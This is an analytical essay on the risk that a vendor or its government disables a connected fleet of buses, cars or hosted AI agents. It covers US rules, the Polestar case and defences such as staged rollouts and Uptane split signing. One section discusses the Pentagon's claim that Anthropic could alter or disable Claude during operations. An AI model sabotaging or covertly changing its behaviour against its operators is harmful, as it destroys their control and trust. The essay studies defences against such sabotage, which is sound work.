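Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible". It told Sustainable Bus (*Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*) that it sends updates only when the operator explicitly approves them, and that the updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the systems that control the vehicle. It keeps its European data on Amazon servers in Frankfurt.

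Some of this disagreement is about what "control" means. Ruter agrees that nobody can drive the buses remotely, but it suspects that somebody could immobilise them, which requires far less control than steering. Yutong's assurance about updates describes how the company uses the link, and such a promise offers little protection if the company's government can order it to break it. The Frankfurt servers may make the data harder for Chinese officials to obtain, but a server's location doesn't determine who can send commands through it.

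Movia, which runs bus services in eastern Denmark, looked into its own Chinese buses after the Norwegian test. It later told Fortune that advisers from the University of South-Eastern Norway had presented new findings at a traffic conference, and that these showed neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. The advisers also stressed that the problem applied to every vehicle with this kind of electronics, whoever made it. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that Denmark's civil protection agency knew of no case in which anyone had deactivated an electric bus this way, but considered internet-connected systems a possible weakness.

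In Britain, the Department for Transport began working with the National Cyber Security Centre that month to understand the technical basis for what the Norwegians and Danes had done. A British operator therefore faced the same choice as Ruter, because there was public evidence of a possible way in but none that anyone had used it.

### The American rule of January 2025

The United States had acted months before Ruter published its results. On 16 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which restricts trade on security grounds, issued a rule on connected vehicles (cars that exchange data with the outside world). The rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), applies to suppliers that Russia or China (including Hong Kong and Macau) owns, controls or can direct.

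The bureau first considered six systems in a car, including its operating system, driver assistance and battery management. Many of the companies that commented wanted a narrower rule, and it settled on two:

| | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Communication by cellular, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and similar links | Restricted from model year 2027 | Restricted from model year 2030 |
| Automated driving | Restricted from model year 2027 | Not restricted |

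The covered communication systems use radio frequencies above 450 MHz, which excludes ordinary key fobs. The rule applies from 1 January 2029 to hardware without a model year. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control also can't sell new connected cars with these systems from model year 2027, even if all the parts and code come from elsewhere. For these carmakers, the bureau treats control of the vendor, rather than the origin of the parts, as the danger.

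The rule has several exceptions. A company can apply for a "specific authorization" to do something the rule forbids, and the bureau can attach conditions. General authorizations cover some low-risk cases without an application. In the proposed version, these included makers of fewer than 1,000 vehicles, cars used on public roads for fewer than 30 days a year, and cars for testing or display. The final rule also lets companies import parts to repair cars from before model year 2030.

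A carmaker may keep using Chinese code written before 17 March 2026, as long as no Chinese or Russian company maintains or alters it after that date. This exception for older software shows that the bureau was most worried about companies that can keep changing the code. Existing code can contain a hidden flaw too, but a company that can still change the code can add one at any time.

The bureau argued that China and Russia can use their laws to compel carmakers and suppliers to cooperate with their security services. Access would let those governments collect sensitive data and manipulate the cars remotely. The bureau added that China had already placed malicious software in American infrastructure networks, and that the Chinese military had set modernisation goals for 2027.

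None of these points shows that a Chinese carmaker has sabotaged a car or plans to. The malicious software is the strongest point, because it suggests that China wants the ability to disrupt American infrastructure. But China planted it by breaking into systems, which it could do without being the vendor.

The law doesn't require proof of intent. A 2019 presidential order lets the Commerce Department ban a type of transaction if it poses, for example, an "undue risk of sabotage" or of catastrophic effects on infrastructure, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security press release on the rule. That is a sensible standard for rare and very large harms, since proof might come only after the sabotage. It also gives officials a great deal of discretion, because almost any connected product from a hostile country poses some risk.

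Ruter's bus falls outside the rule in two ways. The rule excludes vehicles over about 10,000 pounds, and a city bus weighs several times that. It also excludes battery management, the main system in the Norwegian findings. The rule may still make a Chinese battery controller in a passenger car much less dangerous, because the modem the controller would need to receive outside commands can't come from a Chinese supplier after 2030.

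### Volvo and Polestar

The company most visibly hurt by the rule so far is Polestar, a Swedish electric-car brand majority-owned by the Chinese group Geely. In June 2026 Polestar announced that the Commerce Department had refused to authorise its US sales from model year 2027. Mannes and Shepardson report in *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban* that Polestar could still sell its existing Polestar 3 and Polestar 4 cars and would keep servicing them. The company decided not to appeal. Only 6% of its first-quarter sales were in the United States, although an analyst cited in Transport Topics' *Chinese tech rule blocks future Polestar U.S. models* estimated that about $250 million of its 2027 revenue was at risk.

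A month earlier, the department had authorised Volvo Cars, which also belongs mostly to Geely. Kothari reports in *Polestar Still Has No Idea Why The U.S. Kicked It Out* that Polestar complained its Polestar 3 is essentially the same car as the Volvo EX90 and uses the same software. The two cars share a production line in South Carolina. In August Polestar was still asking the department for an explanation.

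Approving one of these cars and rejecting the other would make no sense if the danger were in the code. The decisions could still be consistent if Volvo had shown that people outside China control its updates and Polestar had not. Sweden's trade minister told Automotive News that he had worked closely with Volvo to meet the requirements and that Polestar hadn't asked for the same help. Automotive Fleet adds that Polestar has closer ties to Geely's other brands. But the department hasn't published its criteria, and the law firm Covington (2025) had warned that they would be "specifically constructed for each applicant".

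This secrecy makes the decisions nearly useless to anyone else. For instance, nobody outside the department and the two companies knows whether Volvo separated its update servers from Geely's. If other countries knew it had, they could ask Chinese-owned carmakers in their own markets to do the same.

Politics may not fully explain Polestar's exit either. A dealer in New Jersey has sued the company, claiming that it had been planning for two years to leave the American market and used the refusal as a pretext. This is one side's account in a commercial dispute, but Polestar's small American sales and its decision not to appeal make it more plausible.

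### Ford and the suppliers

Ford imports the Lincoln Nautilus from China, where workers install software that Ford writes in the United States. In June 2026 Ford told Reuters that it had asked for an authorisation to keep importing the car, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). By August the Commerce Department had told Ford that the Nautilus didn't need one. One of America's largest carmakers was still misreading the rule well over a year after its publication, so smaller companies have probably misread it too.

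Ford will stop importing the Nautilus anyway, but not until 2030. Carscoops' *Ford Will Stop Importing Lincoln's Best-Seller From China* (2026) reports that Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, named the rule as one influence. The 52.5% tariff on the car must be another, and their effects are hard to separate. Ford sold 20,050 Nautiluses in the first seven months of the year.

Other companies are also adjusting. AsiaOne reports that General Motors told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains by 2027 and will move production of one Buick model from China to Kansas in 2028. The Italian tyre maker Pirelli warned that the rule might ban one of its products because it has a large Chinese shareholder. Italy's government then limited how many directors the shareholder could appoint, and Pirelli said it would make the product in the United States.

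The hardest part is finding out where software and hardware come from. MEMA, a suppliers' association, asked the department in 2024 whether the restrictions would apply to a single line of code, since teams around the world write software together. Researchers at the Rhodium Group say the hardware rules will be even more difficult, so companies are already working towards a 2030 deadline.

### The Connected Vehicle Security Act

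A new administration can rescind a Commerce Department rule. The Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026 would write the restrictions into law and widen them. Its lead sponsor in the Senate is Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican.

The Senate commerce committee approved the bill on 22 July, but its chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that it would struggle to become law unless its sponsors narrowed it. *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026) reports that the committee's version could ban a carmaker's vehicles if Chinese entities together owned or controlled more than 15% of the company. Senators disagreed over whether this would cover European carmakers and raise costs for American makers of electric cars. Mercedes-Benz, for example, could be covered because two Chinese investors each hold a little under 10% of it, which together exceeds the threshold.

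The 15% ownership test is a poor measure of who can misuse a fleet. Two minority investors can't order engineers in Stuttgart to disable cars, but a Chinese company that supplied the telematics unit and its updates might be able to disable them without owning any shares. The bill covers such suppliers separately, so the ownership test mainly adds companies whose technology would otherwise pass.

Roll Call's *Vote on Chinese car imports bill sought as Xi meets with Trump* (2026) reports that Moreno and a Democratic colleague pressed for a vote on the Senate floor in September, while China's leader, Xi Jinping, was visiting Washington. The bill's main House and Senate sponsors announced on 2 December that they had agreed on a common version, and a House committee published the details the next day. As of 4 December, neither chamber had passed it. EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle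 Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) reports that the House may take it up in the week of 7 December, with no fixed day for a vote.

The House version differs from the 2025 rule in several ways:

| | Rule of January 2025 | House bill, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China and Russia | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Vehicles | Those with restricted systems, or from makers under Chinese or Russian control | Also any designed or made mainly in a listed country, from 1 January 2027 |
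| Software | From model year 2027 | From model year 2027 |
| Hardware | Communication systems, from model year 2030 | Communication systems and some battery electronics, from 1 January 2030 |
| How it ends | The department can withdraw it | After 15 years, unless the commerce secretary extends it |

Adding battery electronics would close the gap that the Norwegian test happened to expose. The penalty is $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Selling one $40,000 car illegally could cost $1.5 million, and illegally importing a thousand of them could cost $200 million. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation.

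The House plans to vote on the bill to ban Chinese cars under an expedited procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Stumpf reports in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* that the bill probably has enough support there. The Senate would vote next, according to Claims Journal's *Bill to Ban Chinese Cars Headed for Vote Next Week, Moreno Says* (2026). President Trump would then have to sign it, and he has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in America.

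### Security and protection from competition

The bill's supporters argue from both security and trade, and it is often hard to tell which they care about more. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026) quotes its chairman, John Moolenaar, on American manufacturing and "predatory trade practices" before he turns to security. His security argument is that Chinese cars are "rolling data collection devices". Moreno speaks of "automotive fentanyl" and lost jobs. The Senate committee's report, which EconoTimes cites, gives more attention than these speeches to the danger that somebody could stop the cars remotely.

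Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, made the security case more fully, arguing that letting Chinese companies control the technology in cars would put personal data, intellectual property and critical infrastructure at risk, according to Ya Libnan's *U.S. Congress set to vote on shutting Chinese automakers out* (2026). The main American carmakers' association also warns about data and wants a permanent ban, but its members would gain from having fewer competitors, as would the unions that support the bill. IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026) reports that several carmakers welcomed the bill in May and asked to work on its details.

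A mixed motive doesn't make the security argument wrong, but it does explain some features of American policy that security alone would not. Tariffs above 100% on Chinese electric cars reduce the number of Chinese cars on American roads, but they don't make the ones still sold any safer. A lawmaker worried only about remote access might have allowed Chinese cars if an American company controlled their communications and updates, but the bill would ban a car designed or made mainly in China even if it contained no Chinese software.

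Stumpf argues that a ban would deprive American buyers of cheap, advanced cars and shelter American carmakers from some of the world's toughest competition. Ma (2026), in *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models*, makes a fair point that the curbs were disrupting American companies' production plans, though the article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with its own interest in the matter. The Congressional Budget Office could not estimate what the Senate version would cost private companies, and nobody has published an estimate of how much sabotage it would prevent.

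### China, Europe and other countries

China deals with foreign carmakers mainly by monitoring their cars. A national standard from 2016, GB/T 32960, requires electric cars to send data to their maker, which passes it on to government-backed monitoring centres. The Associated Press found in 2018 that more than 200 manufacturers, including Tesla, Volkswagen and Ford, were sending positions and dozens of other readings. Since February 2025, carmakers have also had to file over-the-air updates with the industry ministry before releasing them. Under the local-fallback standard that takes effect in 2027, driverless cars in China will also have to be able to cope without remote help.

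These rules let the Chinese government monitor every vendor's fleet, Chinese or American. A regulator that can see updates and fault data from all carmakers might notice a dangerous update sooner. But the monitoring centres also keep records of millions of drivers' movements in a few places, which would be very useful to a spy or a police force. The standard is evidence of surveillance, but it does not show that vendors take orders from the government or that the government has a way to stop cars.

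China's military also banned Teslas from its sites in 2021 over fears about their cameras, Reuters reported. The US Commerce Department made much the same argument about Chinese vendors. Poland's military announced a similar ban on Chinese-made cars in February 2026. Such bans cost little to impose and protect secrets at particular sites, but they don't prevent a vendor from stopping its cars on a motorway.

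The European Union has no general ban on Chinese cars. Instead, it applies two United Nations regulations, on cyber security and software updates, to all new cars. A carmaker must show that it has a system for finding and managing risks and for delivering updates safely. These rules cover intruders and mistakes, which the American ban doesn't, but they offer little protection from a carmaker that follows every procedure and then sends a harmful update on purpose. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed new powers to exclude high-risk foreign suppliers from important sectors, including connected vehicles.

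Europe has more at stake than America because it has far more Chinese cars. Stumpf puts their share of European sales at 14.6% in September 2026. If that share holds and about one in fifteen cars on the road is replaced each year, Chinese brands would make up about 5% of Europe's cars after five years and 10% after ten. In the Manhattan simulation, a stoppage of about that size could split the city at rush hour.

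That 10% would belong to several competing companies with separate servers, so a bad update or a break-in at one of them would stop only a fraction of it. But an order from Beijing would be a common shock that could reach them all, so buying from five Chinese brands gives a city almost no protection against it. The same would be true of AI agents if, as seems likely, the three companies that supply the models for most deployments are all American. A German business that spread its work across all three would be well protected against an outage at one of them but poorly against an order from Washington.

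### What the bans leave in place

The American measures would work quite well against the threat they describe. A vendor can't stop cars in a country where it has none, and a hostile government has no lawful way into a car that contains no modem or software from its country. The exception is cars already on the road, because Polestar will keep supporting those it has sold and will still have the same owner.

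The bill would reduce today's risk only slightly, however, because very few Chinese cars are on American roads, and tariffs and the 2025 rule already keep them out. Its main benefit would be preventing a large Chinese fleet from forming later, since replacing millions of cars would be far harder than refusing to import them.

| Threat to American cars | Effect of a ban on Chinese vendors |
|---|---|
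| Beijing orders a Chinese carmaker to disable its cars | Removed for new cars |
| Chinese hackers break into an American carmaker | None |
| Criminals break into any carmaker | None |
| A carmaker sends out a faulty update | None |
| An American carmaker or agency misuses its access | None |

Most of the flaws that researchers have demonstrated were in the systems of American, Japanese, Korean and European brands, and a ban would not fix them. A determined government that lost its access through a ban could break in instead. That would work less well than access through a vendor under its orders, because a break-in can fail and the carmaker can discover and repair it, while a vendor under orders has no reason to close the access.

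A ban may also make the remaining fleets larger. If Chinese brands would otherwise have won a tenth of American sales, the remaining carmakers would each have about 11% more cars on average, and a fault in any of their update systems would reach more people. Excluding a hostile vendor would probably improve security by more than this reduces it, but a country that did nothing else would be slightly more exposed to ordinary faults.

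Domestic governments are the most awkward case. The Commerce Department objects to Chinese vendors because the Chinese state can compel them. American courts and agencies can compel American vendors too, though usually under laws that let a company challenge the order in public and sometimes win. This large difference depends on courts and elections rather than on the cars' technology.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

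The same argument was applied to American AI companies in 2026. Anthropic had sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets it exclude the company's products from its contracts. The label is normally associated with foreign suppliers that might sabotage equipment.

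The government's lawyers argued in a March court filing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior before or during a military operation if it thought the military was crossing the company's limits. Anthropic denied that it could. Wired reported that Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's work for governments, said in a declaration that the company had no remote off switch for the military's copies of Claude and that its staff could not log in to them. A new version would need approval from the government and the cloud company that hosts it.

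If that description is right, the military had already closed the command channel and added its own control over the update channel, much as Ruter did with its buses. Anthropic could still influence the system through the model itself, because it trains Claude and so decides in advance what Claude will refuse to do. A refusal learned in training works without a link to the company's servers. The Pentagon can test a model before accepting it, but no test covers every situation in which the model might behave unexpectedly.

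On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, however, a federal court in California had considered a parallel designation under another law and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

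The two decisions can both be right about the facts, because a vendor's influence over its model can be a real risk and an agency can still invoke that risk to punish a company for disagreeing with it. The government's better argument is that Anthropic had announced limits on military use, which gave the Pentagon evidence about its intentions as well as its abilities. Neither Ruter nor the Commerce Department had such evidence about the intentions of Chinese vendors. Anthropic's better argument is that it stated its limits openly while negotiating a contract, which a company planning to sabotage its customer would be unlikely to do. The Pentagon could also have bought from another vendor without calling Anthropic a security risk.

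The two disputes also involve opposite fears. The Commerce Department doesn't trust Chinese carmakers because they might obey their government, while the Pentagon didn't trust Anthropic because it might disobey its own. A vendor willing to refuse some orders is a less dependable supplier for an army, but it may be a more dependable one for everybody else who uses the same model, since a government that wanted to turn a fleet of agents against their users would need the vendor's help.

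Every company that trains a model can influence it, including any that replaces Anthropic. If this ability were enough to make a supplier a risk, the Pentagon could not buy any outside model. Choosing a vendor with fewer stated limits would reduce the chance of a refusal during an operation, but it would leave the military just as dependent on a company that decides how the next version will behave.

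## Technical limits on what one vendor can do to a fleet

Banning a vendor leaves its replacement with the same power over a fleet. Engineers can reduce that power by limiting how many units one update or order can reach and by requiring more people to approve it. Some of these limits also slow urgent repairs.

### Staged release

A vendor that uses staged release sends an update to a small share of its fleet first, then to more agents only if no fault appears. In a fleet of 10 million agents with a first stage of 1%, a bad update initially reaches 100,000 agents. If the fault appears in 1 of 10,000 updated agents a day, about 10 agents fail on the first day, compared with about 1,000 if the vendor had updated the whole fleet at once.

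Ten extra failures a day are easy to miss among ordinary ones. If 1 agent in 1,000 fails each day for unrelated reasons, the first stage produces about 100 ordinary failures a day, give or take 10, so ten more could be normal variation. After ten days, the fault has added about 100 failures to about 1,000 ordinary ones. The ordinary total typically varies by only about 32, so the fault is easy to detect. Few vendors will wait ten days on every update, so they also need to notice new kinds of failure.

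Some faults don't show in the first stage of a rollout. A fault triggered by a later date, such as a leap day, causes no failures until that date, and by then the whole fleet may have it. A fault that depends on the size of the fleet also stays hidden. Waymo's confirmation checks overloaded its helpers only when many cars asked for help at once, and a trial on 1% of the cars would not have filled the queue.

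Releasing an update in stages can add risk when the update closes a security hole. Uptane, a published security design for vehicle updates, warns that attackers may compare the old and new software to find out what the maker has fixed. Once the first 100,000 units have the fix, the other 9.9 million may be in more danger than before. This matters less for agents on the vendor's own servers, because outsiders never receive a copy of the software.

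Suppose the vendor releases a fix to 1% of its 10 million agents, then to 10%, 50% and 100%, a day apart. The average agent waits about 2.4 days. If attackers take over 1 in 1,000 unprotected agents each day, they take over about 24,000 during the rollout. Releasing the fix to every agent at once avoids the delay, but if the fix has a 1% chance of disabling every agent it reaches, it disables 100,000 agents on average. Catching the fault in the first stage reduces that average to 1,000. With these invented figures, staging is better as long as attackers take over less than about 0.4% of unprotected agents a day, assuming that a hijacked agent is no worse than a disabled one.

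A vendor rarely knows the attack rate in advance. It can shorten the rollout stages to hours, which would still catch a crash like CrowdStrike's, or switch off the vulnerable feature until the fix has passed its first stage.

### Splitting the power to sign

An intruder who has stolen the vendor's signing key may be able to skip the stages. Uptane makes one stolen key much less useful because a car installs software only when the records in two separate repositories match.

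The Image repository holds the software. People manage it and sign releases with keys they keep offline, for example on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. They typically add to it every two weeks or month. The Director repository runs automatically. It looks up what a car already has, picks suitable files for it to install next and signs the list. The car's main update computer checks both repositories' signatures and rejects a file if their records of it don't match.

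Each repository divides its signing among four roles:

| Role | What its signature vouches for |
|---|---|
| Root | Which keys the car should trust for every role |
| Targets | The size and digital fingerprint of each file |
| Snapshot | Which versions of the file records belong together |
| Timestamp | Whether anything newer is available |

An intruder who controls only the Director can choose among files that people have already signed, but can't add a new one. The intruder could still do damage by choosing an old version with a flaw that the maker has since fixed. Uptane recommends a release counter, which lets a car reject older versions, and a hardware label, which stops a brake computer from installing software made for another model.

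Uptane's *best practices* suggest that a carmaker with eight administrators require at least five of their signatures for the Root role. They suggest requiring three keys out of four for the Image repository's Targets role. The Director's automatic roles need only one key each, because the keys must be available to a connected server and anyone who takes over that server can use them all.

Suppose a release needs three keys out of five, and each key has an independent 1% chance of compromise. There are ten ways to pick three keys from five, so:

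Chance of losing at least three ≈ 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

If an attacker needs three of five keys, and each key has an independent 1 in 100 chance of being compromised, the chance of the attacker getting enough keys is about 1 in 100,000. But if one company holds all five, the chances are unlikely to be independent. The keyholders may use the same login system, work in the same building and report to the same manager. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one event exposes every key, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the figure for independent keys.

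Requiring extra signatures can also delay an urgent fix. If each of the five keyholders has a 10% chance of being unreachable on a holiday weekend, the company will be unable to gather the required three signatures about 0.9% of the time.

A car's smaller computers may be too slow to check everything, so Uptane lets them check only the Director's list. This gives weaker protection if an intruder has the Director's key. Recovery is also expensive. After a break-in at the Director, Uptane advises carmakers to consider updating every vehicle by hand, for instance at a dealer, and inspecting it at the same time. For a company with a million cars, this would amount to an ordinary recall.

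Carmakers can buy this kind of protection. Uptane lists HERE Technologies and Airbiquity as commercial suppliers, but the listing doesn't show how many cars use their products or how well those products have resisted attacks.

### What a valid signature doesn't prove

Uptane is designed for an intruder who controls at most one of its two repositories, and it relies on other tools to catch tampering that happens before an update is signed. It would therefore have delivered both the SolarWinds intruders' code and CrowdStrike's faulty file with valid signatures. Signature checks don't stop an update that is faulty or ordered by a government, because the vendor signs it with its own keys.

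Giving a signing key to someone outside the vendor would make coercion harder. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, a documentation page from Foundries.io, which provides an update service for connected devices, describes how a customer can create and store its own offline signing key. (TUF, or The Update Framework, is the general design that Uptane builds on.) Another page, *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold*, gives two signatures as the default for production updates. If the service holds one key and the customer holds the other, neither can release an update alone.

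A second signer catches mistakes only by examining the update, and many customers lack the skill to do that. An AI reviewer may not help much if a similar model wrote the code. Ghanem proposes testing this by comparing how often a reviewer misses the writer's flaws with how often it misses flaws planted from another source. A reviewer that misses 20% of the writer's flaws but only 5% of the planted ones has a ratio of 4, while a ratio of 1 would mean the reviewer's misses are independent of the writer's mistakes. Rule-based testing tools don't share the model's blind spots for the kinds of flaw they cover.

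Split signing is harder to apply to a hosted agent such as Muse than to a car, which checks signatures on its own computer. A hosted agent runs on the vendor's servers, and whoever controls those servers can skip the check.

### Caps on live orders

Signatures on updates don't stop someone with a stolen staff account from sending ordinary commands. The vendor's servers could limit how many commands each account can send per hour. With a limit of 100, an intruder with one account would need more than a year to unlock a million cars. The limit wouldn't protect a person whose stalker wants to unlock only that person's car.

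A cap works only where the intruder can't change it. The Kaspersky auditors had full control of a carmaker's servers, so they could probably have removed any limit set there. Uptane points out that a car can itself limit how often it accepts updates, which protects it from a flood of them even if an intruder controls the repository. But a car has no count of how many others have received the same order, so it can't enforce a fleet-wide limit.

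Vendors sometimes have good reason to command every car at once, as Waymo did when it told its cars to park during the San Francisco power cut. A vendor could let a single operator tell all the cars to find a parking place, but require two people to approve any order for more than a few cars to stop immediately.

Existing request limits on software agents mainly keep one organisation's systems from overloading. Trout and colleagues propose circuit breakers that would slow or isolate whole populations of agents when their behaviour looks abnormal, much as a stock exchange halts trading. Nobody has shown that these would work on a large fleet, and a false alarm could itself stop thousands of agents.

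### Separate groups

Dividing a fleet into groups with separate servers, keys and staff accounts can limit break-ins, outages and attacks that spread. The best division depends on the threat. A server failure can stop every robotaxi in a city if they all belong to one group, but only a tenth of them if the vendor spreads each of ten groups across many cities. Robots that can infect their neighbours need to be grouped by building instead, so that an attacker who takes over one warehouse doesn't gain control of servers used in another.

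The division fails if anything still reaches all ten groups, such as one administrator's password or an update the vendor sends to every group on the same day. Keeping the groups separate also takes more work. Uptane allows extra repositories, but recommends a single Image repository for almost every carmaker because running several would take significantly more effort.

### Working without the back end

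Waymo's update after the San Francisco power cut and China's 2027 standard are both meant to let cars handle situations without the back end. This takes a lot of work because engineers have to prepare the car for every situation in which it used to request help.

A vendor has less control over units that can work offline. Uptane notes that a vehicle may stay offline long enough to miss updates, including replacements for old keys. An offline vehicle also can't receive an order to stop, so the vendor loses its quickest way of ending a hijack or disabling a dangerous feature. The best compromise may be to limit how long a unit can work offline. For example, a robotaxi that loses its connection could finish the current trip and then park.

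A hosted agent has fewer fallbacks. According to Trout and colleagues, some services switch to a smaller model when they are overloaded. A small model on the user's own computer could take over during an outage, at least to tell the user which payments had gone through. If it tried to finish the job, it would probably make more mistakes than the hosted model.

### An owner's power to refuse or reverse

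Owners who can delay updates get some protection from faulty and malicious ones, as LiteLLM users on older versions did. Ruter plans to delay updates to its buses for the same reason, and the buses' SIM cards can be removed, which also protects against live orders.

The same power also lets owners delay fixes. If 30% of owners wait a week to install updates, a faulty update that the vendor withdraws within days misses 30% of the fleet, but those owners also stay exposed for a week after a security fix is released. The choice is most useful to an organisation like Ruter, which has staff who can examine an update, whereas most private car owners would have to guess whether to install it.

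Letting an owner reverse an update is riskier than letting the owner refuse it, because an intruder could use the same function to bring back an old flaw. Uptane's release counter exists partly to prevent this. A maker can release the old code again under a new number, but then the maker, not the owner, decides when to go back.

A person who uses a hosted agent usually can't refuse a change to it, but a business that builds its own agent on a fixed version of a rented model may be able to keep that version until the developer retires it. Trout and colleagues warn that when a developer withdraws a widely used model, many businesses' risks can change at once.

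### A second vendor in reserve

A business can also keep a second vendor ready to take over when its main one fails. Trout and colleagues report, without giving a figure, that most companies that build applications on AI models do this. The backup helps least with mistakes that different models share, and it may not help when a cloud provider fails. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking behind AI agents, so two rival models may well run in the same data centres.

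A large failure could also overwhelm the backup providers. Suppose three model providers each handle a third of all requests and could each handle 20% more. If one fails and its customers split evenly between the other two, demand on each rises by 50%. Each can then serve only 120 of every 150 requests, so a fifth of them fail, including some from customers who had never used the failed provider. Trout and colleagues suggest shared rules for spreading demand among providers, which would prevent the worst overloads but wouldn't add capacity.

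A backup vendor makes personal agents somewhat easier to hijack. If two companies hold access tokens for the same email account, an intruder can steal them from either. The user could avoid this by giving the second company access only when the first one fails, but switching would then take longer. A robotaxi passenger doesn't have this problem and can order a car from another company, unless the stopped cars have blocked the road.

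### What UN rules require of carmakers

Two regulations from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which the European Union applies to new cars, require some of these safeguards.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a carmaker to have a certificate for how it manages cyber security, valid for at most three years, and approval for each type of vehicle. The approval authority checks the documents and arranges tests on a vehicle. The carmaker must consider a long list of threats, including employees who abuse their access, attacks that shut down the back end, stolen signing keys, and software altered before an otherwise sound update process. It must keep watching for attacks until the last vehicle of that type is off the road, and report the results at least once a year. If the reports or repairs are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate.

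UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires vehicle makers to record each software update's purpose, the systems it may affect and confirmation that it passed its tests. Users must be able to learn beforehand what will change and afterwards whether the installation worked, but this doesn't give them a right to refuse the update. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, adds that a vehicle should be able to return to its previous software after a failed update. That protects against an interrupted installation, but an update that installs correctly and then makes the vehicle drive badly probably doesn't count as failed.

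The European dates come from *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK approval authority. Both regulations began to apply to new types of mass-produced car in July 2022. The cyber security rules extended to existing types in July 2024 and to existing small-series models in July 2026.

These rules would probably have helped in several of the earlier cases, because they make someone responsible for the servers as well as the car. But they mostly regulate procedures, and don't, for example, require a rollout to start with 1% of the fleet or limit how many cars one command may reach.

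The rules also don't cover every company or country. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, so a supplier's duties come from its contracts with manufacturers. A firm such as Spireon, which supplied tracking devices for many makes, could fall outside those contracts if it sells directly to owners. The United States isn't a party to the UN agreement behind the regulations, so the regulations don't apply to Waymo's American fleet.

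Enforcement is still changing. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that Germany raised a case in which enforcement ran into problems because one authority had certified a carmaker's management system and another had approved the vehicle. Britain warned in April 2026 that requiring a single authority would have "huge consequences" for makers that use several. In May it joined Germany and three other countries in proposing amendments to the authorities' duties. The task force is also considering remote operation of automated vehicles, which the Wuhan and San Francisco stoppages have made more urgent.

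### What binds the vendors of AI agents

No regulator appears to require the vendor of a hosted agent to get its update system approved before selling the service, as a European carmaker must. The EU's AI Act does place duties on developers, and Trout and colleagues note that it requires serious incidents to be reported, both for high-risk uses and by providers of general-purpose models. Much of that information will go only to the authorities, so rival vendors may not learn from it. An agent that shops and answers email may not count as high-risk.

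Reed and colleagues examined British financial regulation, data protection and the rules for online platforms, and found that these generally hold the business using an agent responsible for controlling the risks. A bank may be unable to do that when its agent's behaviour depends on a model that another company trained and updates. The developer may keep a known weakness confidential, or a weakness may appear only when the bank connects the model to its own systems. Reed and colleagues want regulators to divide responsibility among the companies in the supply chain according to what each knows and can control, while keeping the business that uses the agent primarily responsible.

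That would help a lot with faulty updates. Today a regulator can fine a bank for what its agent did, but the bank can only make the developer release the next version in stages by negotiating a contract that requires it, which a small customer has little chance of getting.

### Insurance when everyone claims at once

Insurers could encourage safer fleets by charging careless vendors more, but so far they have mostly limited their own losses. Trout and colleagues report that AI insurance policies exclude large outages at model providers and cap payouts in the tens of millions of dollars.

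Insurers are cautious because their business depends on customers' losses being independent of one another. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and about 30 of them claim $1 million each in a typical year. The insurer can plan to pay about $30 million. If one model provider's faulty update leads all 1,000 to claim, the insurer owes $1 billion. Signing up more customers doesn't reduce this risk, and Nagaraj and Lee give the same reason for preventing shared shocks.

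Insurance caps are small compared with the losses a large fleet could cause. If a fault made each of Muse's 10 million agents repeat one $200 purchase, the loss would be $2 billion, and a $50 million policy would pay $5 per account. Depending on its wording, a policy may also treat thousands of claims from one update as a single event and apply its limit only once. Trout and colleagues want insurers to specify when claims count as a single event.

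They also warn that most existing cover is accidental, because it comes from ordinary cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI and aren't priced for it. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. A single court decision that makes vendors liable for more kinds of harm could increase claims under many of these policies at once.

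Excluding provider failures protects the insurer but leaves a business without cover for the failure it can do least to prevent. It also gives the insurer less reason to check whether the business has a working backup. Trout and colleagues believe that insurers could offer billions in cover by 2030 if they pooled incident data and estimated the losses from a once-in-a-century failure. Several contributors to their report work for insurers that would profit from this market. Still, the idea has a good precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity and whose standards helped them reduce losses.

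### Which safeguard fits which failure

The table assumes that each safeguard works as designed and that the vendor hasn't switched it off.

| Safeguard | Bad update | Server outage | Stolen staff access | Attack spreading between units | Harmful order from the vendor or its government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Limits faults that show early | No help | Little help | No help | Little help |
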